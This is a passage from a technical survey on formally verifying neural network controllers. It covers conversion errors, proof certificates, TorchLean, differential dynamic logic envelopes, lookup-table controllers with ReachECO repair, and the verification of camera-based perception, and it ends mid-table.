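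Vibecheck, which came second, had no incorrect results among the more than 3,000 properties it settled. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The record is impressive for largely machine-written code, but the competition would catch a false proof only if another tool found a counterexample. Some benchmarks have known answers. One encodes 100 random logical formulas as networks, each of which has a counterexample exactly when its formula can be true, which is the case for half of them. Ladner and colleagues plan to explore scoring tools against such answers.

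### How a network changes on its way to the hardware

Many engineers train networks in PyTorch, a Python library, and export them to ONNX, a file format that represents a network as a graph of standard operations. Verifiers and inference engines each read the exported file with their own code. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) warns that the network's meaning can change at each conversion. If a team deploys the same file it verified, an export error does not invalidate the proof, but tests of the PyTorch version no longer apply to the deployed network. If the verifier and the inference engine interpret the file differently, the proof is about a function that the hardware doesn't compute.

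Padding, the zeros that a convolutional layer adds around its input, is one possible source of such a difference. Take a layer that adds up three neighbouring numbers and then moves two places along. One program might add a single zero at the end of the row, and another might add one at each end:

```
Input row:              1  2  3  4

One zero at the end:    (1 + 2 + 3)   (3 + 4 + 0)   gives  6, 7
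One zero at each end:   (0 + 1 + 2)   (2 + 3 + 4)   gives  3, 9
```

Both versions output two numbers, so the next layer accepts either without an error. Suppose each input can vary by 0.1 and the property requires the second output to stay below 8. A verifier that uses the first version finds that this output lies between 6.8 and 7.2, and correctly reports that the property is proved. If the hardware uses the second version, the output is always at least 8.7, which violates the property.

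Memory layout can cause the same problem. Two pixels, each with a red and a green value, may be stored as red, red, green, green or as red, green, red, green. A neuron meant to add the two red values in the first layout would instead add the first pixel's red and green values in the second.

George and colleagues give an example in which software adds biases along the wrong axis of a table of scores. The table has one row per input and one column per class, and each class has its own bias. Suppose two inputs both have scores of 2 and 1.5, and the class biases are 0 and 1. The correct totals are 2 and 2.5 for both inputs, so the second class wins. If the software instead adds the first bias to the first row and the second bias to the second row, the totals are 2 and 1.5 for the first input and 3 and 2.5 for the second, so the first class wins both times. When there are as many inputs as classes,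 the dimensions match either way, so there is no visible failure.

These errors change many outputs, so engineers can usually find them by comparing the original and converted networks on a few inputs. In Rane's tests of ordinary classifiers, strict single-precision conversions never changed a decision, which suggests that common converters handle standard networks well. Errors that affect only rare inputs are harder to find. Some exporters run the program once on a sample input and record the operations it performs. If a controller's code has a separate rule for emergency braking below five metres, and the sample distance is 80 metres, the exported file may omit that rule. A comparison on ordinary driving data would then show no difference.

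A property can also change meaning between tools. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's language for properties, had no precisely defined syntax and no standard parser, so each team wrote its own and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. Version 2.0, which the competition introduced in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared parsers for several programming languages. A shared parser removes these disagreements, but a bug in it could affect all the tools that use it at once, as the bug in auto_LiRPA did.

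### Certificates and small checkers

Anyone can check a reported violation by running the network on the counterexample, but a reported proof is harder to check. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, considers verifying the verifier itself close to infeasible for a mature tool. A more practical method is to have the verifier output its reasoning as a proof certificate, and then have a separate, much simpler program, the checker, confirm each step. Developers of SMT solvers adopted this method earlier.

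For networks with ReLU, Marabou's certificates rely on the Farkas lemma. It states that if a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by suitable non-negative numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction, such as 0.1 ≤ 0. The small network from the first section, with neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1) and output y equal to the first minus the second, illustrates the method. The property is that y never exceeds 0.6, so any violation would have y ≥ 0.6. The certificate splits this into four cases:

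| Active neurons | What a violation would require | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | y = 0 and y ≥ 0.6 | 0.6 ≤ 0 |
| First only | y = x, x ≤ 0.5 and y ≥ 0.6 | 0.1 ≤ 0 |
| Both | y = 1 − x, x ≥ 0.5 and y ≥ 0.6 | 0.1 ≤ 0 |
| Second only | x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5 | 0.5 ≤ 0 |

In the second row, for instance, adding 0.6 ≤ x to x ≤ 0.5 and cancelling x leaves 0.6 ≤ 0.5, or 0.1 ≤ 0. The certificate lists the splits and the multipliers for each case. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that each sum is a contradiction. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers, or on whether a person or a machine wrote the verifier.

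The proof checker can have bugs too. Marabou's first checker was an unverified C++ program, which raised doubts about its floating-point calculations. Desmartin and colleagues then wrote a checker in Imandra, a theorem prover that can both run code and prove properties of it. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved it correct. Komendantskaya describes it as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

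A correct checker still needs a correct description of the network. A checker would have caught the average-pooling bug if it had derived the pooling constraints itself, but not if it had taken them from auto_LiRPA. A certificate in exact arithmetic also applies only to the idealised network, so the effects of rounding in the deployed network must be analysed separately.

Producing proofs is also difficult for large networks, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) adds that verifiers have to switch off some optimisations when they produce proofs. It proposes proving the property for a smaller abstract network, then proving separately that this network over-approximates the original.

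CORA builds the abstract network by removing neurons whose outputs have similar bounds. Suppose two neurons have outputs in [0.9, 1.0] and [0.95, 1.05], and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Together they contribute between 1.8 − 1.05 = 0.75 and 2.0 − 0.95 = 1.05. CORA can delete both neurons if it adds the interval [0.75, 1.05] to the next neuron's bias. The over-approximation proof has to show that both neurons' bounds are correct and that the new interval contains every possible contribution.

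To save work, the proposed procedure first refines the abstraction to remove spurious counterexamples, and generates both proofs only once the property holds for the abstract network. If either proof attempt fails, it refines the abstraction further. Elboher and colleagues expect smaller proofs because the abstract network has fewer neurons, but they describe the work as preliminary and leave its evaluation for later.

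### TorchLean and what remains trusted

The trusted computing base of a guarantee is all the software and hardware that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Certificates shrink it by replacing a large verifier with a small checker. George and colleagues' TorchLean framework aims to shrink it further by defining, running and verifying a network inside Lean, a programming language and theorem prover. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every proof.

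A TorchLean network is a graph of operations, each with a precise mathematical definition. The same graph can use real numbers for proofs, a model of single-precision numbers for execution, or intervals for bounds. Users don't have to export a network written in TorchLean to a separate verifier. The dimensions of each table of numbers are part of its type, so Lean rejects layers whose dimensions don't match. Adding a bias across rows or columns is an explicit operation, which makes the mistake in the earlier example easier to see.

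| Part of the system | What supports it | What remains trusted or unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a TorchLean program into a graph | A proof for a restricted class of programs | Translation of arbitrary programs |
| Computing bounds on outputs | Proofs for a selected set of operations | The strongest theorems do not cover other operations |
| Certificates from outside verifiers | A Lean program that recalculates or checks the bounds | The checks do not cover the outside verifier's own methods |
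| Single-precision arithmetic | A proof that relates the executable model to a mathematical model of rounding | That the real processor matches the model |
| CUDA kernels, the routines that run on Nvidia GPUs | Stated conditions and tests | That each kernel computes the operation it stands for |

In TorchLean, Lean's kernel verifies theorems itself, whereas a "checked" result comes from running a Lean program on a particular certificate. George and colleagues ran such checks on 30 robustness properties of digit classifiers in the competition's format. A Python script converted the ONNX and VNN-LIB files, and the Lean program then used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which the kernel cannot reason about. Both the script and that arithmetic are part of the trusted computing base for these results.

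TorchLean's own methods proved six of the 30 properties. Two of these methods succeeded, and the faster took about 14 seconds. An outside α-CROWN program reported 13 properties as verified in about eight seconds, but its results count as TorchLean guarantees only after the Lean checker replays them.

Running a precise model of floating-point arithmetic is slow. In one experiment, George and colleagues refined a neural controller by searching for states that violated a stability condition. One refinement stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's model of single precision, roughly 80,000 times as long. The model is useful for defining what the deployed network should compute, but a controller that must respond many times a second would need faster code.

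Larger networks usually run on a GPU. TorchLean can call CUDA kernels, but its proofs cover only the mathematical operations those kernels are meant to perform. To apply a proof to the GPU's output, engineers have to assume that each kernel handles dimensions, number formats, memory layout and rounding as specified, and that any differences caused by the order of additions stay within the stated tolerance. Removing those assumptions would require a formal model of the GPU's instructions and a proof that the compiled kernel implements its operation as defined. George and colleagues mention verified kernels only as a possible future step, so TorchLean's guarantees do not yet extend to inference on a GPU.

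## Controllers designed so that the proof covers the hardware

Engineers can close part of this gap by planning for the hardware before proving the controller safe. They can prove a controller safe for every error up to a fixed bound, then generate code whose error stays within that bound. They can also train a controller that is itself a digital circuit, so that the verifier analyzes exactly the function that the hardware computes. Both approaches can give guarantees with no time limit, whereas most closed-loop proofs cover only a few seconds.

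### Control envelopes

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a formal language for systems in which a program controls physical motion. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, use the example of a robot that drives along a corridor towards a wall. Its distance from the wall is p, and it chooses a new velocity v at least once every T seconds. In dL, the robot and its controller form a short program:

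```
( v := *;  ?(0 ≤ v ≤ Vmax and T·v ≤ p);
  t := 0;  {p' = −v, t' = 1 & t ≤ T} )*
```

The first instruction gives v an arbitrary value, and the test after the question mark discards any value that fails the condition. The part in braces lets the distance shrink at rate v for any time up to T. The final star repeats the cycle any number of times. If α is this program, the formula [α] p ≥ 0 means that p is at least zero after every possible run. A run may stop at any moment within a cycle, so the formula also covers the time between commands.

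The first line of the program is the control envelope, the set of commands proved safe in each state. A network can learn to choose among these commands to improve comfort or reduce energy use. *CESAR* (2023) describes an envelope for a train, which may always brake but may accelerate only while it is far enough from the end of its permitted track. The paper also presents a way to derive such conditions automatically.

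A proof that covers unlimited time needs a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start and every cycle preserves. For the robot, the invariant is p ≥ 0. During one cycle the distance falls to no less than p − Tv, and the test ensures that this is not negative. The invariant therefore holds after any number of cycles. Engineers can write such proofs in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, even when the differential equations have no explicit solution.

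### From an envelope to a network

A method called ModelPlex turns an envelope into a controller monitor, a formula that is true only if the envelope allows a given command in a given state. For the robot, the monitor for a new velocity v⁺ is 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ Vmax and Tv⁺ ≤ p. In the monitor's original use, described in *ModelPlex*, a program checks each command from an unverified controller during operation and switches to a fallback if the check fails.

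VerSAILLE, the method introduced in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, applies the monitor before deployment instead. A network verifier has to prove that

for every state x, if x satisfies the invariant, then the network's command in x satisfies the monitor.

If this holds, the envelope allows every command the network gives. The proof about the envelope then ensures that the invariant is still true one cycle later, when the same argument applies. The verifier analyses only one evaluation of the network and does not have to calculate the plant's motion.

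Teuber and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple formula in place of a network. For Vmax = 10, it is equivalent to v = 10p/(p + 10), which is never negative and never above 10. With T = 1, v also never exceeds p, because p + 10 is at least 10. The formula therefore satisfies the monitor for every p ≥ 0, and the robot never hits the wall. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, notes that any network that satisfies such a specification inherits the guarantee. After retraining a network, engineers need to repeat only the check on the network.

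Realistic envelopes are harder to check because they contain nonlinear terms, such as the square of the speed, which determines braking distance, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. VerSAILLE's verifier, N³V, divides the inputs into regions, approximates curved boundaries with straight lines, and tests possible counterexamples against the exact condition. The largest networks it had verified by 2024 had 270 ReLU neurons.

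Those networks came from VCAS, the vertical collision-avoidance system, which switches networks according to the previous advisory. N³V analysed eight of them for encounters with an intruder in level flight. It proved that the two used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, taking about 20 minutes for each. The other six were unsafe. In one case, a network reverses an earlier instruction to climb, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The two networks that had passed also failed when the intruder was allowed to climb or descend.

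### How a small error breaks a safe envelope

These proofs cover the idealised network and assume that the plant carries out its commands exactly. For the robot at p = 0.3, the formula gives a velocity of about 0.291, which leaves the robot 0.009 from the wall after one cycle. If the actual velocity is higher by 0.01, the robot hits the wall.

Braking earlier doesn't help, because the robot cannot move backwards to undo an error. Suppose it is at a distance of 1 from the wall and the controller always commands zero velocity. A persistent error of 0.01 still moves it 0.01 closer in every cycle, so it reaches the wall after 100 cycles and hits it in the next. At p = 0 the envelope allows only v = 0, and any forward error causes a collision.

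Allowing velocities from −Vmax to Vmax solves this problem. If the error is at most δ, the controller can choose any v for which p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0. At the wall, this means reversing at a speed of at least δ. Teuber and colleagues prove that the new envelope can tolerate errors up to Vmax/2. This is the limit because the robot's actual velocity at the wall must lie between −Vmax and 0, so a command of −Vmax/2 leaves room for an error of Vmax/2 in either direction. If there is a second wall at distance W from the first, the error must also satisfy δT ≤ W/2, or the robot might avoid one wall only by hitting the other.

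### Errors as an opponent's moves

To apply this reasoning to other systems, Teuber and colleagues model each control cycle as a game:

1. An opponent changes the sensor reading by up to a fixed amount.
2. The controller chooses a command from the envelope, based on that reading.
3. The opponent changes the command by up to another fixed amount, which stands for rounding errors, inaccurate motors or both.
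4. The plant moves, with the opponent also choosing any behaviour the model leaves open.

An envelope is robust if the controller has a strategy that keeps the system safe whatever the opponent does. Teuber and colleagues give two conditions that software can check without solving the whole game:

- Robust envelope: for every state in the invariant and every sensor error, some command in the envelope remains allowed under every output error.
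- Safe network: for every state in the invariant and every sensor error, the network's own command remains allowed under every output error.

Checking the envelope first can prevent a lot of wasted training, because no network can pass the second check against an envelope that is not robust. A failed robustness check is not always conclusive, though, because the system may never reach the state that causes the failure.

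For the robot, Teuber and colleagues subtracted 0.5 from the formula, giving v = 10p/(p + 10) − 0.5, and allowed errors of 0.25 in both the distance reading and the velocity. If the robot is at the wall but its sensor reads 0.25, the formula gives a velocity of about −0.256. An output error of 0.25 changes this to −0.006, so the robot still backs away, but only just. KeYmaera X proved the formula safe under these errors for both one wall and two.

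### Fixed-point code within the error bound

The last step is to generate code whose rounding error is within the output error bound used in the proof. A fixed-point number is an integer with an implied binary point. With eight bits after the point, cutting off any further bits changes a number by less than 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004. A program called Daisy calculates how such errors can add up over a computation. It increases the number of bits until the total error is within the bound, then tries to remove bits from individual variables.

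For the robot, 32-bit code has a rounding error of at most 0.00000537 and takes 68 clock cycles on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. The proof allows an output error of 0.25, so Daisy could use at most 17 bits, which reduced the time to 30 cycles. However, this allocates the whole allowance to rounding and leaves none for errors from an inaccurate motor.

Teuber and colleagues then applied the method to larger networks for cruise control and VCAS. The cruise-control networks have 256 ReLU neurons and, in the continuous version, more than 12,000 weights and biases. The VCAS networks are the two that N³V had already proved safe without rounding.

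| Network | Verification without errors | Verification with errors | Code generation | Bits needed at uniform precision | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.53 h | 32 | 567 |
| Cruise control, three commands | 59 s | 1 min | 2.01 h | 32 | 579 |
| VCAS after "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.73 h | 42 | 655 |
| VCAS after "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.82 h | 42 | 656 |

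The original envelope for continuous cruise control was not robust because it allowed any situation in which full braking would avoid a crash. At the edge of the envelope, the brakes had to work perfectly. For example, a car closing at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to match the speed of the car ahead if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. At 7.9 it needs 25.3 metres, so a car that starts braking 25 metres away will crash. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope and proved it robust. The existing network then passed with an error of up to 1.0 in its acceleration command.

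The second cruise-control network chooses between full braking, constant speed and full acceleration, so rounding can switch its command abruptly. The proof therefore has to show that wherever an output error of up to 0.01 could change the command, the new command is also safe.

In these larger networks, using different precisions for different variables reduced the total number of bits by only 2.1% to 6.2% and hardly changed the running time. The main benefit is the proved error bound. The running times are already short enough for control, since 656 cycles take less than seven microseconds on a chip running at 100 million cycles per second.

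The VCAS result covers only two networks, so it does not prove the whole system safe. If one of them issues a different advisory, another network takes over, and it may be one of the six unsafe ones. The proofs also depend on the verification software being correct. N³V uses nnenum, which was among the tools that gave incorrect results in the 2026 open-loop competition.

When a network is too large to verify, engineers can still enforce a safety envelope around it. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* explains that *ModelPlex* monitors cannot be executed directly because they calculate with real numbers. *VeriPhy* converts a dL model into machine code and proves that the safety results still hold with machine arithmetic. The guarantee still depends on the physical environment matching the model, which verified monitors check during operation.

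The synthesis method of Abate and colleagues accounts for rounding errors when the plant is linear, meaning that its next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command. The method proposes a controller that makes the plant stable, then checks its safety and uses any counterexample to guide the next proposal. The median run took 7.9 seconds, but the method assumes that the controller can measure every state variable.

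### Controllers made of lookup tables

Engineers can also avoid rounding errors by choosing a controller with an exact finite form. Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, replace the multiplications in a neural network with small lookup tables. Their controllers work in four stages:

1. Compare each measurement with a fixed list of thresholds and record a 1 for each threshold it reaches. With thresholds at 10, 20 and 30 metres, a reading of 25 metres becomes 1, 1, 0.
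2. Pass these bits through layers of lookup tables. Each table takes up to six bits as input and returns one stored bit, so a six-input table has 64 entries.
3. For each command, count the ones in its share of the final bits.
4. Use another table to convert each count into a command.

Training adjusts the table entries and the connections between tables, using an approximation of the gradient because the tables change in jumps. The finished controller is a digital circuit. Its thresholds divide the state space into finitely many cells, and the controller gives the same command everywhere within a cell. Bak and Tran obtained a similar structure by rounding the inputs of existing networks, but here the cells are part of the controller from the start.

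The loss in performance depends on the task. Kresse and Lampert trained controllers for five simulated walking and running robots, using two layers of about 1,024 tables each. On four robots, the scores were comparable to those of ordinary networks. On the fifth, HalfCheetah, the median score was 7,500, compared with 11,500 for ordinary networks, because the robot learned to run but was slower. Increasing each layer to 16,384 tables and using finer thresholds raised the score to more than 10,300.

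The standard lookup-table controllers needed two or three clock cycles and about two billionths of a joule per command on a small FPGA, not counting the conversion of inputs and outputs. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (2025) describes alternative controllers that keep the usual network structure but use two- or three-bit integers for weights and internal values. These took between 21 and more than 24,000 cycles on the same FPGA. Training lookup-table controllers takes a lot of resources, however, and Kresse and Lampert currently consider it feasible only in simulation.

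### Repairing a controller that fails verification

An exact controller can still be unsafe. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) introduces ReachECO, which repairs lookup-table controllers when a closed-loop proof fails. ReachECO first calculates which states the system can reach from its starting states, using boxes that each lie within one cell of the table, so the controller's command is known exactly and only the plant's motion needs over-approximation. The calculation also covers the motion between commands.

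If a box can reach an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for a different command that avoids it. The dangerous decision may have come several steps earlier, as when a car is already going too fast to stop, so ReachECO goes back one step at a time until it finds commands that keep every continuation safe. Different repairs may require different commands in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one assignment that satisfies them all and stays close to the original controller. ReachECO then repeats the forward calculation from the first step the changes affect. If all the states reachable at one step were already reachable at the step before, the proof holds for unlimited time.

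The repair becomes a small additional circuit that detects when the state is in a repaired cell and adds a stored correction to the count that determines the command. The correction is zero in every other cell. The circuit runs alongside the controller and does not delay its output.

Kresse and colleagues first tested ReachECO on five cruise-control circuits that had caused collisions in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for unlimited time. The proofs apply to starting states that make up about 96% of the states in which the cars are less than 100 metres apart and closing but braking can still prevent a collision. When ReachECO was given the states that make a collision unavoidable, repair and verification took two seconds on average, and the added circuit was about a tenth of the controller's size. Without that information, they took 19 seconds,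 and the added circuit was about a sixth of the controller's size. By comparison, retraining ordinary ReLU networks until N³V could verify them took an average of 29 minutes.

The second test was spacecraft docking, the benchmark that no tool in the 2025 or 2026 closed-loop competition could settle. ReachECO proved three lookup-table controllers safe until docking, from a larger starting region than the competition uses. These proofs do not settle the original benchmark, which has a different controller. One circuit needed no changes, another needed changes in five cells, and the third needed changes in 3,309 of nearly 700 million cells, which almost doubled the circuit's size.

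The circuit that needed no changes is proved safe only for starting positions between 70 and 120 metres from the dock along each axis. When Kresse and colleagues tested it from random starting points on a circle of radius 130 metres, most of which lies outside that region, it broke the speed limit in 4.4% of runs.

In the third test, a car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller was safe in all 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed. The simulations may have missed a rare failure, or the verifier's over-approximation may have included states that the car cannot reach. If the over-approximation was the cause, the repair changed a controller that was already safe so that its safety could be proved.

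### What the proofs still assume about plants and sensors

ReachECO's repairs have so far been limited to plants with two or four state variables. At the docking controller's resolution, a plant with ten variables would have about 10²² cells. ReachECO examines only the cells the system might reach, but Kresse and colleagues still consider larger systems the most important challenge. VerSAILLE does not calculate the plant's motion, but it requires an envelope that has already been proved for the plant.

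Both methods also depend on simplified plants. In both cruise control models, the car ahead keeps a constant speed, so even a guarantee for unlimited time does not cover braking by that car. ReachECO's model also lets the following car brake at up to 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity and far more than ordinary tyres can deliver. These proofs demonstrate the methods, but a real car would need a new model and a new proof.

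Teuber and colleagues' method can include sensor errors, as it does for the robot, but in their continuous cruise-control and VCAS cases the errors affect only the output, and the networks receive exact measurements. ReachECO assumes that the controller always identifies the correct cell. A small sensor error near a boundary can make it choose the wrong one, and the circuit may then give a command that the proof does not cover for that state. To cover such errors, the verifier would have to check each box with the commands of every cell the sensor might report.

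## Camera images and learned perception

When a controller's input is a distance, engineers can state the range of distances a proof covers. But many vehicles use a camera and a neural network to estimate where they are, and no formula gives the set of images a camera might produce at a given position. The same stretch of runway looks different in low sun, in rain or with fresh skid marks. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a mathematical model in their proofs, and the guarantee depends on how well the model matches the camera.

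### Why nobody can write down the inputs

A common test case is TaxiNet, a neural network from an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. From a camera image it estimates the crosstrack error p, which is the aircraft's distance from the centre line, and the heading error θ, the angle between its direction and the line. In a small version that verifiers can handle, the image has only 8 × 16 grey pixels, and the steering angle is

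φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

where p̂ and θ̂ are the network's estimates. The state has two variables, but the image has 128. It is easy to state that the aircraft starts within 10 metres of the centre line. To state the same condition for images, engineers would have to define every arrangement of 128 grey values that looks like a runway from there. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that no established method does this for real-world images.

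Local robustness is a poor substitute, because small movements can change pixel values a lot. Suppose a row of pixels shows a white line one pixel wide on a black background. If the aircraft drifts enough to move the line by one pixel, one pixel changes from white to black and its neighbour from black to white. A region that lets every pixel change by that much contains every possible image, including one with no line.

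### Generative models in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from the training images. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's position and heading and two latent variables, extra numbers that account for differences between images taken in the same state. The method had four steps:

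1. Collect 10,000 images from a flight simulator, covering a 200-metre stretch of one runway.
2. Train a GAN on them, then train a smaller ReLU network to imitate its generator, because most verifiers cannot handle the original design.
3. Connect the small generator to the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, so existing closed-loop methods can analyse it.
4. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bound the steering angle in each, and calculate which cells the aircraft can reach next.

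The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If its initial heading is within 10 degrees of straight, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. The analysis was inconclusive for some states near the edge in which the aircraft points outwards.

These results hold only for images the generator can produce. At a fixed position and heading, only the two latent variables can change the image, so the generated images form a surface of at most two dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. A camera image will almost never lie exactly on that surface, so the generator does not over-approximate the camera. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that the generator is unlikely to reproduce even its training images exactly. They measured the distance from each training image to the nearest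 generated one, which is useful for comparing generators but doesn't extend the proof to the images in between. The proof would apply to the camera if it covered every image within some distance r of the surface and every camera image lay within that distance. Katz and colleagues left combining generated images with added noise to future work.

The latent variables of a GAN also have no physical meaning, so it is unclear which conditions a proof covers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) instead train a generator whose latent variables are physical quantities that affect the image, such as the lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. The verifier lets these quantities change freely from one frame to the next, which includes the case where they stay constant. On images of the runway not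 used in training, a version with 50,000 parameters had a typical pixel error of 0.037, compared with 0.041 for the small GAN generator, which has 232,000 parameters. These errors are averages, so they do not bound the largest error.

Akinwande and colleagues mainly tested an emergency braking system that must stop a car before it hits an obstacle. The earlier method in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) had left 38% of the starting states undecided on greyscale images generated by a GAN. With the same GAN, they settled all 10,000 cells of starting states, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failing run in each of the other 3,464. With their own generator and colour images, they proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 undecided, nearly all of them not yet analysed. A failing run with generated images may be spurious,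 because a camera might never produce those images.

More accurate perception can also be harder to verify. In the colour version, a perception network with 98,000 parameters had an average distance error of 0.38 metres, and the method proved 120 cells safe in about ten hours of GPU time. A network with 1.73 million parameters and a different design reduced the error to 0.17 metres, but the method proved only ten cells safe in the same time. All the images came from a driving simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a camera.

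### Geometric models of the image

Another option is to calculate the image from the state, as computer graphics does. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, divide a scene into objects and give each one a rule for how it moves when the state changes. In one example, a pendulum with two linked arms, the first arm rotates by its joint angle θ₁. The second rotates by θ₂ and, because it hangs from the end of the first, also shifts by (r cos θ₁, r sin θ₁), where r is the first arm's length.

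The method then combines the objects into one image. For a single object, each pixel is

α × (object colour) + (1 − α) ×

where α is 1 if the object covers the pixel, 0 if it does not, and in between at an edge. If θ₁ lies between 45 and 50 degrees, the method calculates an upper and a lower bound on every pixel, each a linear function of the angles. A verifier can carry these bounds through the network and the equations of motion. Because the bounds are sound, the result contains every state the modelled system can reach, which a proof with a learned generator does not ensure for the scene the generator imitates.

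The remaining error comes from whatever the drawing rules omit. For a taxiway, such rules could predict where the edge lines appear in the image, but not skid marks, glare or dirt on the lens. Estornell and colleagues tested their method on three standard control problems with simple computer-drawn scenes, where the rules can be almost complete. Laser scanners pose a similar problem, since physical models of them predict stray reflections poorly.

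### Contracts between perception and control

A perception contract gives, for each true state, a set of estimates that the perception system might produce, which avoids the need to model images. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes two requirements. The contract must contain the real system's estimates over some range of environments, and the controller must keep the vehicle safe for every estimate the contract allows. In their crosswind example, Daggitt and colleagues assume that each reading is within 0.25 metres of the true value, which is a simple perception contract.

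Engineers can prove the second condition, but they can only test the first because it depends on the camera, the network and everything in view. The two conditions can also conflict, because a contract wide enough to contain the real errors may be too wide to prove the controller safe. *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022) fitted contracts to a simulated drone camera at five levels of fog. In the thickest fog, the contract had to be so wide that the safety theorem no longer applied.

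A bound on the size of the error also has to cover errors that persist. Suppose TaxiNet's position estimate is always one metre too far to the right and its heading estimate is correct. The steering formula gives zero only when p̂ and θ̂ balance, so an aircraft travelling straight settles where p̂ = 0, one metre to the left of the centre line. That offset is harmless on a runway that extends 10 metres to each side, but the average error across many flights could be near zero even if some flights had a large persistent error.

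Contracts can also work in the opposite direction. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) learned a rule that takes an estimate and returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. A controller that allowed for the whole set landed a quadcopter safely on a pad, but one that used only the estimate failed.

### Error rates estimated from test images

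If perception errors are frequent but usually harmless, a worst-case bound may make a proof impossible. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, instead estimated how often each error occurs. They used a larger version of TaxiNet, with 24 layers and colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, and grouped its outputs into five positions and three headings. They then counted its answers on 11,108 images. These are the counts for heading:

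| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. For example, when the aircraft is heading straight, the estimate is correct with a probability of 4,748/7,035, or 67.5%. These probabilities replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees. For 30 steps, this calculation took less than a tenth of a second, regardless of the network's size.

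The team also added a check that rejects suspicious images and takes new ones. About 82% of images passed, and on those the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%. The calculated probability of an accident also fell.

The model's error now comes from the estimated rates, including the zeros in the table. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced an estimate of "right", so the model gives that error a probability of zero, although the data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final result, but they left out errors that never occurred in the data and could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

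A larger problem is that the model draws each estimate independently, given the aircraft's state. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and heading left. In the model, the aircraft leaves the taxiway if the network outputs "centred and straight" three times in a row. At the measured error rates, the probability of this is about one in 61,000. But if low sun causes the first error, it will probably cause the next two as well. The probability could then be as high as one in 23, even with the same error rates for single images.

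### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound on a new one without a model of the camera or the network. Suppose engineers have recorded N errors on calibration data, for which they know the true state. To get a bound that holds with probability 1 − α, they sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.2 metres, the new error will be at most 1.2 metres with a probability of at least 95%.

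This works because the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so its chance of being one of the 95 smallest is 95%. This requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent errors from the same distribution are exchangeable, but errors recorded on sunny days are not exchangeable with a new error in fog, because the new one is more likely to be large.

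The 95% is also an average over possible sets of calibration data. With 99 independent errors, the true coverage of the bound from one set varies around 95% with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Engineers who need a stronger guarantee can use a larger sample or take the bound from slightly higher in the sorted list of errors.

### What a 95% bound means for 100 frames

Suppose an aircraft's approach to a runway produces 100 camera frames, and in each frame the position error is within 1.2 metres with a probability of exactly 95%. A closed-loop proof that assumes this bound needs it to hold in all 100 frames. The chance of that depends on how errors in different frames are related:

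| Relation between frames | Chance that all 100 errors are within the bound | What happens |
|---|---|---|
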